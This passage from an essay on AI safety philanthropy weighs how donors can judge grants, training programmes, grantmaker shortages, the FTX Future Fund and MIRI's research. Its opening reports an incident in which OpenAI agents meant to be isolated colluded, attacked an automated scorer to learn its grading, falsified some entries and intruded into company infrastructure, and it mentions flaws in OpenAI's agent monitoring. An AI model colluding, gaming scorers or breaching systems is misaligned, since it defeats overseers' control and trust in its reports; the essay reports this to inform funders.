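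Over several years, donors had paid for people who knew how to study AI agents and could go to OpenAI's offices at short notice. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they estimate they used about $400,000 of free access to its models. METR also refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones, so Anthropic's co-founders cannot donate to it while they work there. A consulting firm could have supplied some of the same skills, but OpenAI would have been its client.

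*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, rather than to steal the answers. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them minor. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

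The public would have known less without this work. METR's 91-page report was the most comprehensive account of the incident to that point, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. OpenAI published 38 pages of its own, which covered a longer period in less depth and drew partly on the investigators' findings.

The investigation was also hurried and narrow. The team had six days on site, spread over three visits, and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so it delegated much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. Cotra said the team learned some of the most important things about how the agents organised themselves only on the last day. OpenAI could redact non-public information and set the scope, which excluded whether its planned fixes would work and the agents' intrusion into its own infrastructure.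 Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, considers that intrusion probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their choices in drafting the report, though they stand by its conclusions.

It is harder to establish what OpenAI changed as a result. On 18 August, eight days before the investigators published, OpenAI announced several changes to its safety practices and said it was rewriting its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It cited the breach itself and the possibility that its next model, Astra, had reached a critical level of hacking ability. The investigators may still have had some influence, because they had already given OpenAI two private reports. OpenAI's *Hugging Face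 Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that their assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis, but it also credits outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, with checking key findings and helping to identify improvements.

A separate pilot review that summer provides better evidence of an effect. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and OpenAI later told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards. Neither group had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

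Donors also cannot credit the investigation with the introduction of the Frontier Act, which came before the investigators had entered OpenAI's offices. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, has pointed to the attack as a potential catalyst for laws on AI. But Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that his colleagues Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and that it would let the government suspend AI development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

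In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Donations may have led to this. The report's details alarmed people, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded in September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access", and the agreements followed. But OpenAI also had other reasons to make them. Anthropic had said it would set up a similar programme, and OpenAI itself ties the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by leading technology companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI the same week over what it called a loss of control. Some outside assessment would probably have happened anyway, though METR's earlier work may have affected who carried it out and how well.

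The access is also less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to a smaller assessment by METR than METR had proposed. The arrangement could do harm if the public mistakes a limited assessment for a thorough one and becomes less likely to demand a better one.

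The donations to METR and Redwood thus succeeded at the early steps between a grant and lower risk. Able people took the jobs, found things out, and probably got some faults repaired. How much that lowered the chance of a catastrophe is as uncertain as it was before the attack, even though this is one of the best-documented cases.

### Training programmes

Coefficient Giving lists two training programmes among its successes, and donors have figures for both. MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) pairs early-career researchers with expert mentors, and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact has taught online courses to more than 4,500 people, some of whom now work at the United Nations, the UK's AI institute and large AI companies. The MATS figure is more informative because it measures the share of participants who ended up in the field.

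A donor still can't tell from this how many of them would have ended up there anyway. People who apply to MATS already want to work on AI safety, and the programme picks the most promising of them. Suppose a programme spends $50,000 on each of 100 people and 80 later join the field, but 65 of those 80 would have joined anyway through a doctorate or a job at an AI company. (All these numbers except the 80 are invented.) The programme added only 15 researchers, so its sponsor paid about $333,000 for each, rather than the $62,500 it appears to have paid. If the field has more qualified applicants than paid posts, some of those 15 have also taken jobs that other people would have done nearly as well.

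To learn whether the invented 65 should be 20 or 75, someone has to track applicants who didn't get in. Those who narrowly missed the cut-off are a better comparison group than all rejected applicants, because they are much more similar to the people admitted, whereas the programme turned most of the others down for a reason. It would be better still for a programme to choose among its borderline candidates by lot and compare the careers of those it admitted and rejected five years later. This is one of the few places in AI safety where a randomised trial would be practical, and it would cost little compared with the programme.

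The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs programmes of this kind, modelled several of its own in 2023. It measured research in "quality-adjusted research years", each a year of one researcher's work weighted by the person's productivity and the topic's relevance to safety. It calculated the benefit as the research participants would do with the programme minus the research they would do without it. This is the right calculation, but again nobody observed what participants would have done without the programme.

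Even a perfect trial would measure careers rather than risk. Coefficient Giving advertises that MATS has alumni at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Donors who think safety staff make those companies more careful will count these alumni as successes, but donors who think the companies are the main source of the danger, and that talented staff help them go faster, may count some of the alumni as losses.

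### Scores that rise by themselves

Donors to technical research often look at benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed that these can badly mislead. The study combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, for dozens of language models, and checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed that score. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. More capable models tended to do better on it. Other benchmarks had little connection with capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were less safe. "Safetywashing" is the paper's term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

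The models tested are now out of date, and the individual correlations may have changed, but donors can still be misled in the same way. Suppose a donor pays a team to make models more truthful, and over two years the score on the team's chosen benchmark rises from 50% to 70%. If the models would have reached 68% just by becoming more capable, her donation added two points. Companies would have paid for the other 18 anyway, because customers want capable models. If the greater capability also makes the models more dangerous, the risk rises along with the safety score.

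A high correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark worthless. A model that gets fewer facts wrong really is safer for someone who asks it about medicines. It is just a poor measure of what a donor achieved. (Cybench and LAB-Bench are a different case, since their makers designed them to detect dangerous abilities, and a rising score on them is a warning.)

Other things that donors count can also rise without help from donations. Coefficient Giving observes that AI progress has greatly increased both the number of qualified researchers interested in safety and the political appetite for advocacy. A charity that trained people or lobbied for laws over the past few years would therefore probably have seen its numbers improve even if it was ineffective.

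### Whether a few large successes can pay for the rest

Under its old name, Coefficient Giving described its approach as "hits-based giving", in which a few very large successes are supposed to make up for many failures, as they do for an investor in start-ups. If a funder makes 50 grants of $10 million, and 49 achieve nothing while one lowers existential risk by 10 basis points, the whole portfolio cost $50 million per basis point, half of what Zhang was willing to pay. A high failure rate therefore doesn't show that a funder did badly.

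Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, cites "the compounding value of early bets" as a lesson of a decade of grantmaking. His example in Stanford Social Innovation Review is housing. In 2015 his organisation began to support the small movement against American zoning laws that restrict building, and one grant let Brian Hanlon, a Forest Service employee who organised in his spare time, organise full-time. Hanlon went on to found California YIMBY, which campaigns for more homes. The first money into a neglected field can plausibly do far more than later money into a crowded one. If early AI safety grants helped create a field that now attracts governments and other donors, counting only the papers each grant funded would miss most of the grants' value.

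An AI safety funder that has made 50 grants can't tell which of them, if any, was a great success, so it doesn't know what to fund more of. An investor in start-ups, by contrast, eventually finds out which company made the money. In housing, researchers can look up which laws passed and how many homes were built afterwards, even if they disagree about who deserves the credit.

A funder can learn a little from whether a government or company adopts a grant's work. Suppose that one of the 50 grants is the great success, that such a success has an 80% chance of being adopted, and that each failure has a 20% chance. The funder will then see about ten or eleven adopted grants, each with roughly a 7.5% chance of being the success. That is almost four times the 2% it started with, so a sensible funder should pay attention to adoption. But about nine in ten of the adopted grants will have done nothing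 to reduce the risk, and if the funder copies their common features, it will mostly be copying failures. The real odds may be worse, because some grants can increase the risk. People still argue over whether Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was one of those.

Berger told Smith that the early AI bets had "aged really well" because the world is now seeing what his colleagues predicted years ago. This is good evidence that they understood the danger before most people did, and a donor choosing an adviser should give it weight. But it doesn't show that the grants reduced the danger, since people can predict a danger correctly and still fund work that does little to prevent it.

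Funders can learn in other ways. They can stop supporting groups that hire badly or publish nothing, since a grant can't reduce risk if its first steps fail. They can also change their minds about which work matters. In its 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI makes technical safety research more valuable, and said it was glad that a smaller fund had been paying for such work in the meantime. It seems to have corrected that mistake by watching AI improve and debating the implications, since the results of its own grants could not have shown how much the delay had increased risk.

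## The people and organisations that money depends on

Even a funder that knows what work it wants to support has to find people who can do it. A grant for technical research needs a grantmaker (someone who finds and judges projects for a funder) to decide that a group deserves the money, researchers to take the jobs, and somebody competent to manage them. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can spend well in a given period with the people and organisations it has. Any money beyond that goes to weaker projects or buys the same work at a higher price.

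Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates output to the amount of each input. A simple one for AI safety is

*output = M*<sup>0.3</sup> × *L*<sup>0.7</sup>

where *M* is the field's money and *L* is the number of skilled people in it, both as multiples of today's level. With ten times the money and the same people, output only doubles, because 10<sup>0.3</sup> is almost exactly 2. Ten times the people on the same money would produce five times as much, and ten times both would produce ten times as much. The exponents are illustrative. If they were 0.5 each, ten times the money would slightly more than triple output.

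If risk falls in proportion to output, a shortage of skilled people also makes risk reduction more expensive. Assuming Zhang's $100 million per basis point is today's average cost, the next basis point costs about $333 million, because 1% more money adds only 0.3% more output. With ten times the money and the same number of skilled people, the average cost would be $500 million and the next basis point would cost about $1.7 billion. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety will have grown about sixfold from 2024 to 2026. If the whole field's money grew that much while the number of skilled people doubled, output would be about 2.8 times as high.

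In the extreme case, extra money alone adds nothing. A field of 1,000 researchers who each needed $300,000 a year for a salary, an office and computing time could use $300 million a year, and another $1 billion would go unspent until more researchers joined. Real fields are more flexible, because money can also buy faster computers, assistants and perhaps AI systems that do some of the research. But anyone who says a field has more money than it can use is assuming something close to the extreme case.

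### How the shortage moved after 2015

People in effective altruism have changed their minds several times about whether money or people are scarcer. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Benjamin Todd recalled arguing in 2015 that the movement's funding had grown faster than the number of people interested in it. He called this a "funding overhang" and thought it had led to shortages of particular skills. By July 2021, he believed the overhang had grown, because investments had risen sharply and FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had created new wealth. Ugarte's *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet* cites Todd's best guess at the total, $46.1 billion in committed funds. Much of this was wealth that rich supporters intended to give away, so the total rose and fell with the value of their assets.

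A year later the surplus seemed to have gone, although FTX was still in business. In *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, Todd (2022) regretted having popularised the term, because it suggests that there is a correct amount of money and that anything above it is useless. He preferred to talk about the bar, meaning how good a project has to be for funders to support it. He wrote that extra money had been useful all along, though its value had changed. He thought that moving the bar by a factor of two would rarely change anyone's decision, but that a factor of five or ten might. In the formula above, having ten times the money with the same people makes the next dollar worth a fifth as much, which just reaches the factor of five that Todd thought might change decisions.

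### What the FTX Future Fund tried

The Future Fund, which FTX's charitable arm launched in February 2022, is the closest the field has come to an experiment in spending a lot of money quickly. According to Fortune (2022), the fund aimed to spend at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps ten times that. AI was only one of many areas it funded to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

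FTX Future Fund's handful of staff couldn't judge all its grants themselves, so they delegated some of the work. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* explained that independent, part-time "regrantors" would each get a budget, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. The fund wanted them to find projects it would have missed. Its staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and paid them according to the quality and volume of their grants. The programme started with 21 regrantors and grew to more than 100 within months. The fund also held an open call for applications, and its staff made some grants directly.

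By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which $20 million went to AI.

| Who found the projects | Grants | Money | Average grant | The fund's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | The approach it was most excited about |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $380,000 | Fine, but took about twice as long as hoped |
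| Staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | Pretty good, but the best would mostly have found money elsewhere |

More than half the money went to the 25 grants that staff chose, and the fund itself said the best of those projects would largely have gone ahead without it. Regrantors found many projects that the staff would not have known about, but they had spent less than a third of the $100 million or more available to them, and over half had made no grants. So most of the fund's money went to the grants that probably made the least difference per dollar.

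Speed helped in some cases. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full-time. Leach also had a law firm's job offer to answer. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he accepted the grant. A funder that took three months to decide would probably have lost him.

The open call brought in more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund supported 4% of them. It had hoped that technology entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism would propose new projects, but most of the applications it liked came from people already in the movement or working on these problems. It had also asked for projects that could grow very large, and some applicants responded by requesting tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at the outset. The fund wanted projects that would start small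 and grow once they showed signs of working. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job, who might never have heard of the fund, to work out a coherent plan. That seems right, so the open call was a poor test of whether money can attract outside founders.

The fund made all of these assessments itself, about four months after its launch, when few of the projects could have produced anything. It had partly randomised who received a budget and who could only recommend grants, so it might have learned more by comparing the two groups' choices years later. It planned to review the programme more systematically in October.

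### Damage from the fraud and damage from haste

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments. One grantee, Korbinian Kettnaker, had started a doctorate at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting $158,000 from the fund. When the money didn't arrive, his college gave him until the end of January to replace it, and he left on 1 February.

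People who had already received money from FTX risked having to return it. American bankruptcy law can require recipients to return payments from the 90 days before a filing, and FTX's new managers were trying to recover money for its customers. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that its two charities, which housed 80,000 Hours and other projects, had paid the bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they received from FTX in 2022. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy, reported that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, and that many people with grants of less than $50,000 had also received letters asking for repayment. The estate's deadline for filing new claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

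The fraud would have left grants unpaid and led to demands for repayment even if the fund had studied each application for a year. Paying grantees sooner wouldn't have protected them either. If Kettnaker had received the whole $158,000 in October, the payment would have fallen within the 90 days, and he might have had to return it.

Fast spending did cause problems, and they were visible before anyone outside FTX knew about the fraud. The staff spent much of their time debating borderline applications, and many regrantors never used their budgets. Rosenfeld warned in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (April 2022) that the movement's spending often looked wasteful and self-serving. He also thought that generous funding gave people a financial reason to adopt the movement's beliefs, and made everyone more reliant on the judgement of a few grantmakers. William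 MacAskill, a member of the Future Fund's team, shared some of these worries. In *EA and the current funding situation* (May 2022), he warned against paying for harmful or mediocre projects, but argued that funders could also fail by being too timid, and that this mistake was harder to notice and perhaps more likely.

Even without fraud or haste, a field that grows by relying on one donor is at risk if most of that donor's fortune is in one company's shares or one kind of asset. A fall in the price can leave people without the income they were counting on. They can lose their funding in a week, and a researcher who has given up a doctorate or a career to join the field may need years to recover. A fast-growing organisation therefore has reason to keep reserves and seek several funders.

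### Too few grantmakers, and projects nobody proposes

After FTX failed, money was short again, but by May 2026 the complaint was a shortage of grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute in 2012, now leads a team of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, but that only a tiny number of advisers could find and check projects for them. He expected each new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If it hired one fewer, he wrote, those millions would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving often hired fewer people than planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

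Muehlhauser's figures show how hard it would be to spend a lot more money, though he was writing a job advertisement and so had reason to make the shortage of grantmakers sound severe. Suppose donors wanted to give another $2 billion to AI safety in a single year, which is a tiny part of the new AI fortunes. At $30 million to $100 million per grantmaker, the field would need 20 to 67 more grantmakers. One reader of the post estimated that about 50 work full-time today.

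The grantmakers spend much of their time on projects for which no good application has arrived. Coefficient Giving, for example, wants a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and better technology for verifying compliance with agreements about AI. To start such a project, its staff have to work out what is missing, find a founder and help set up the organisation. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals to make room for this work, though Muehlhauser would rather have had enough staff for both. He acknowledged that founders are also scarce, but thought grantmakers could find more if they had more time to look.

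Several readers doubted that the shortage was real. One, a former temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five established organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The fund hires people for a month or two to find groups like these and give them millions of dollars. He asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving needs so many more grantmakers and these groups still lack money.

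Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it is looking for other donors, so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving, or because its next project is useful but not better than the alternatives. Coefficient Giving may also not have had time to check whether the organisation needs more money. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications, which is quicker than creating new organisations.

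The two may be describing different parts of the field. An established group with a good plan may lack only money, so a donor can help it without hiring anyone, while an organisation that doesn't exist yet needs a founder and a grantmaker long before it needs $10 million. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In its 2025 appeal, it said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next AI safety grant, partly because Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. The estimate comes from an organisation that was seeking new donors, but if it is right, money was still scarce in those places while other money went unspent until a grantmaker had time for it.

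Another reader compared the roughly 50 grantmakers with about 1,400 people working on AI safety, and thought one grantmaker for every 28 people was already plenty, especially as many of those people work for companies or governments and don't need grants. He suspected that grantmakers were on average more talented than the people they fund, so hiring more of them would take good people away from research. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it was more relevant to count everyone who could work in the field if funded. That number is more useful, but nobody knows it, and using it wouldn't resolve the concern about talent. If a researcher becomes a grantmaker and moves $30 million, the switch is worthwhile only if she improves the use of that money by more than her own research would have been worth.

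Funders can also create a shortage by setting their standards too high. One job-seeker complained that organisations keep telling the public that AI safety has too few people, then tell rejected applicants that too many applied. Both statements can be true if most applicants lack the skills that matter. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, said that many bright and committed candidates lacked important traits, and that senior people were much scarcer than beginners. Muehlhauser said his team had hired several people straight from university who were soon directing a lot of money, but that it could take on only so many before it needed more managers. 80,000 Hours also warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that there is no well-developed route into grantmaking. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the funders' standards are right, because the rejected applicants never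 got the chance to do the work.

One way to find good grantmakers is to give more people small budgets and promote those who spend them well. A reader suggested this to Muehlhauser, and the Future Fund did something similar when it gave more money to its most active regrantors. The idea continues at Manifund, a platform founded in 2023 that lets regrantors make independent decisions, sometimes within days, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

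Coefficient Giving has meanwhile enabled each grantmaker to give away more money. It has shortened its investigations, and it says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It has also made larger grants. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, which include biosecurity as well as AI, date from 2026. Approving $160 million for Resolution takes less work than approving 160 grants of $1 million, but Resolution's leader, Irving, must then do most of the searching and judging. Larger grants therefore help much less if the field is short of good researchers and managers, and a mistake about one recipient wastes more money.

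### Whether money can create the people it needs

Donors can try to increase the number of skilled people by paying higher salaries, training beginners and helping founders start organisations where more people can work. If these efforts worked quickly, skilled people would be scarce only for a short time, and the formula's *L* would soon catch up with *M*.

Coefficient Giving is trying this for founders through Project Tailwind, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects, which it launched in autumn 2026. It says in *Project Tailwind* that it wants "philanthropic founders", entrepreneurs who care more about solving big problems than about making big profits. It will use talent scouts, direct approaches, workshops and pitch days, and pay a reward to anyone who refers a successful founder. This goes well beyond the Future Fund's three-week open call. The Future Fund had planned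 to try recruiting founders directly later in 2022, but FTX collapsed that autumn.

It is too early to judge whether Tailwind works. Muehlhauser has said that much of Coefficient Giving's success in creating new organisations came from finding people outside its immediate networks, who used its grants to build large groups that filled important gaps. That suggests a wider search can help, though he didn't name them or say how many others had failed. Catalyze Impact, which helps founders start AI safety organisations, has helped produce several new groups, including Luthien, which is trying to make AI control methods usable in real products, and Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks. Whether these founders add to the field depends partly on what they would have done otherwise. A founder who leaves a good safety group and hires four of its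 researchers starts a new organisation without increasing the number of people working on the problem.

Training adds people more reliably, but most of it is slow. One Future Fund grant paid up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks, or about $5,000 each if the course filled. Students can find out from a course like that whether they like the subject, but it doesn't prepare them to lead a research team. Kettnaker's doctorate was supposed to take four years. Hazell once suggested that the senior grantmakers Coefficient Giving lacked would need six or more years of work experience.

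Training programmes also take time to grow. According to Berger, MATS began in 2019 as a student side project with a $250,000 grant. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time. *What's wrong with grantmaking* reports that someone is building a course for grantmakers too. These programmes could relieve the shortage by the early 2030s, but they will help much less if AI becomes dangerous within the next few years. Coefficient Giving takes that possibility seriously enough to have a team planning for it.

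Higher pay works fastest, because an experienced person can change jobs within months. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it supports to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for the best people. Some of the people they hire will be new to the field, and others will come from other safety groups. As an invented example, suppose a group raises its offer from $200,000 to $300,000 and hires ten people, seven of them from other safety groups that can't replace them. The group spends $3 million a year and the field gains three people, which is $1 million a year for each. If the other groups then have to match the offer, a $100,000 raise for 1,000 people already in the field costs $100 million a year before anyone new joins.

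Paying to hire researchers away from other groups can still help. A researcher may do better work at a stronger group, and higher pay may keep people in the field who would otherwise leave for companies that build AI. To learn how many people a pay rise brought into the field, a funder could ask recruits what jobs they left, what other offers they had, and whether their old employers had replaced them. Without this information, the funder can easily mistake competition for the same researchers for growth in the field.

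AI companies are an obvious place to recruit, and Coefficient Giving thinks many of their staff could do more good by starting their own projects. An engineer who moves from making models more capable to safety work adds to the safety field and may slow her old team a little. When a safety researcher leaves a company, the effect depends on the replacement. If the company hires someone nearly as good from outside the field, the field gains a person, but if the post stays empty, the donor has paid to move safety work out of the company that has to act on it.

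## Why knowledge is hard to buy

A donor who has recruited able researchers still has to decide whether to believe them. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), John Wentworth argued that money often can't solve this problem. His example is Jeff Bezos, then the richest man in the world. There is probably some way to spend a billion dollars that would cure cancer within five years, and somebody may already know it. But thousands of people would claim to know, many of them sincerely, and Bezos can't tell which of them is right. Similarly, Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year that a dairy farmer protected his wife and children by giving them cowpox. The king could easily have afforded the farmer's treatment, but he couldn't distinguish it from the other cures healers were offering.

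Wentworth adds that when money is plentiful, progress depends on whatever money can't buy, which he thinks is often knowledge. The essay's claim that knowledge can become the limit is hard to dispute. Its stronger claim, that knowledge usually is the limit above some level of wealth, needs separate evidence in each field, because a shortage of skilled people or time may limit progress first.

A larger reward can't make up for a buyer's poor judgement. Suppose 1,000 people say they can cure cancer and one of them is right. The buyer's advisers have a 90% chance of approving the right proposal, but they also approve 5% of the wrong ones. They will probably approve the right proposal along with about 50 wrong ones, so each approved proposal has less than a 2% chance of being correct. Doubling the reward will attract more claimants without making the advisers better at judging them.

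A rich enough buyer could fund all 51 and see whose patients recover. Louis XV could similarly have had doctors expose each healer's patients to smallpox and count how many fell ill. (Edward Jenner did much the same in 1796, when he gave a boy cowpox and then tried to infect him with smallpox.) The experiment would have been cruel, but the king would have found the right treatment without understanding why it worked. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest where nobody can run such a test.

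### Three kinds of purchase

A donor can most easily buy a known product, such as computing time, security equipment, a place on an existing course, or a run of an existing test on a new AI model. She can compare prices and check that the product arrived, though it may not lower the risk.

She can also buy checkable research, where nobody yet knows how to get the result but everyone would recognise it. Examples include a cure for cancer and a proof of a mathematical conjecture. In AI safety, a donor might pay for a training method that stops models from obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and test it on examples the researchers haven't seen. Some work on AI control is also checkable, because a second team can try to get past the safeguards and count how often it succeeds. Much of this research will fail, but the donor will usually find out when it does.

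Research is hardest to buy when experts disagree about what a solution would look like. Examples are developing a theory of how to give a superhuman machine safe goals, and judging whether a particular model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues call such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways. All four worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, now leads Resolution.

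They think alignment research contains more of this than research on making AI more capable. An engineer who wants a model to write better code can measure whether it does. But nobody can safely give a possibly dangerous model real power to see whether it abuses that power, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply about the dangerous one. Whole fields can get such judgements wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 changed their minds. Physicists had decades to correct their error, but AI developers who release a dangerous system because of a mistaken theory may not get the chance.

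A donor might fund several teams to guard against misleading results. If three studies indicate that a model is safe, and each has an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all three are misleading is one in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten, and the donor has paid for one check while believing she has three. Bowkis and colleagues consider combining such overlapping evidence one of the most important tasks that people do badly.

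Many projects include more than one kind of purchase. For example, a mathematician can check each line of a proof in a paper about AI goals, while experts still disagree about whether the theorem is relevant to real AI systems.

### MIRI's research programme

MIRI, called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012, later spent several years on research without an agreed test. In 2017 it began looking for what it called "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Its researchers hoped to design AI that people could understand and direct, without relying on the repeated small adjustments that companies use to train today's models. MIRI kept most of this work private, though it involved much more programming than MIRI had done before.

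With donors' support, MIRI doubled its research team in two years, to about 20 people. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) put expected spending for that year at slightly more than $7.4 million, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from others. Spending $7.4 million each year from 2017 to 2020 would have totalled about $30 million. The new programme probably cost much less, because the team was half the size at the start and MIRI was also running other research.

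In December 2019 MIRI said it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly to be ready before very powerful AI arrived. Soares didn't know whether it had failed because they carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the theory behind it was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project.

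A donor who gave to MIRI in December 2019 couldn't have inspected its research, because it was secret. She depended on MIRI to tell her when the work was failing, and to its credit, it did so within a year. A less candid group could have kept reporting steady progress, and its donors would have had no way to know. The secrecy also meant that other researchers could learn little from the failure about which ideas to avoid or try again.

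Donors did get some published work. MIRI's favourites from 2020 were Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new mathematical way of describing an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. Other mathematicians can check the proofs, but it is much harder to judge whether the theories will help anyone build safe AI, which is what the donors were paying for.

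More money probably wouldn't have saved the programme in 2020. MIRI described its funding situation as good, didn't hold a fundraiser that winter, and had already hired most of the researchers it planned to add. Extra money earlier might have helped, depending on which of Soares's explanations is right. If the idea was sound but the team carried it out badly, a second, independent team might have succeeded, though MIRI would first have had to share its secrets. If the theory was wrong, more researchers would at best have found this out sooner. If they had found out in two years rather than four, twenty people would have had two more years to try something else. That would have been worth paying for, but a funder would have found it hard to justify a bigger budget on the grounds that the programme would fail sooner.

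In 2024 MIRI wrote that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research. Its leaders had lost faith in their own research programme, and by 2020 they were also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals others had made. If they are right, donors should move their money from research to advocacy, as MIRI did. But a donor who couldn't judge MIRI's research can't easily judge its pessimism about other people's work either.

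### Prizes and their judges

With a prize, a donor doesn't have to decide in advance who is likely to succeed, and doesn't pay for most of the failed attempts. AI safety donors have offered prizes several times. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *From Announcement* that their AI Alignment Prize drew more than 40 entries in two months, far more than they had hoped. They paid six winners a total of $15,000, three times what they had planned. Paul Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which ran a larger and better-documented contest in early 2022.

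ARC asked entrants to work on "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, which means getting an AI to say what it knows. In ARC's example, a camera watches a diamond, and an AI predicts what the camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and hack the camera so that a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong. The AI may still know about the theft, because it models what is happening in the room. ARC wants to train a "reporter", a second program that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions about it, such as whether the diamond is still there.

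A reporter that translates what the AI knows and one that says what a human looking at the screen would believe would do equally well in training. People can mark answers only in cases they understand, and in those cases both reporters say the same thing. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the humans, which is when an honest reporter is needed.

Entrants had to propose a training method that would favour the honest reporter. For each earlier idea, Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* described a situation in which it would fail, and a new proposal qualified if it would work in all of those situations. ARC offered $5,000 for any qualifying proposal, and up to $50,000 for one that it hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

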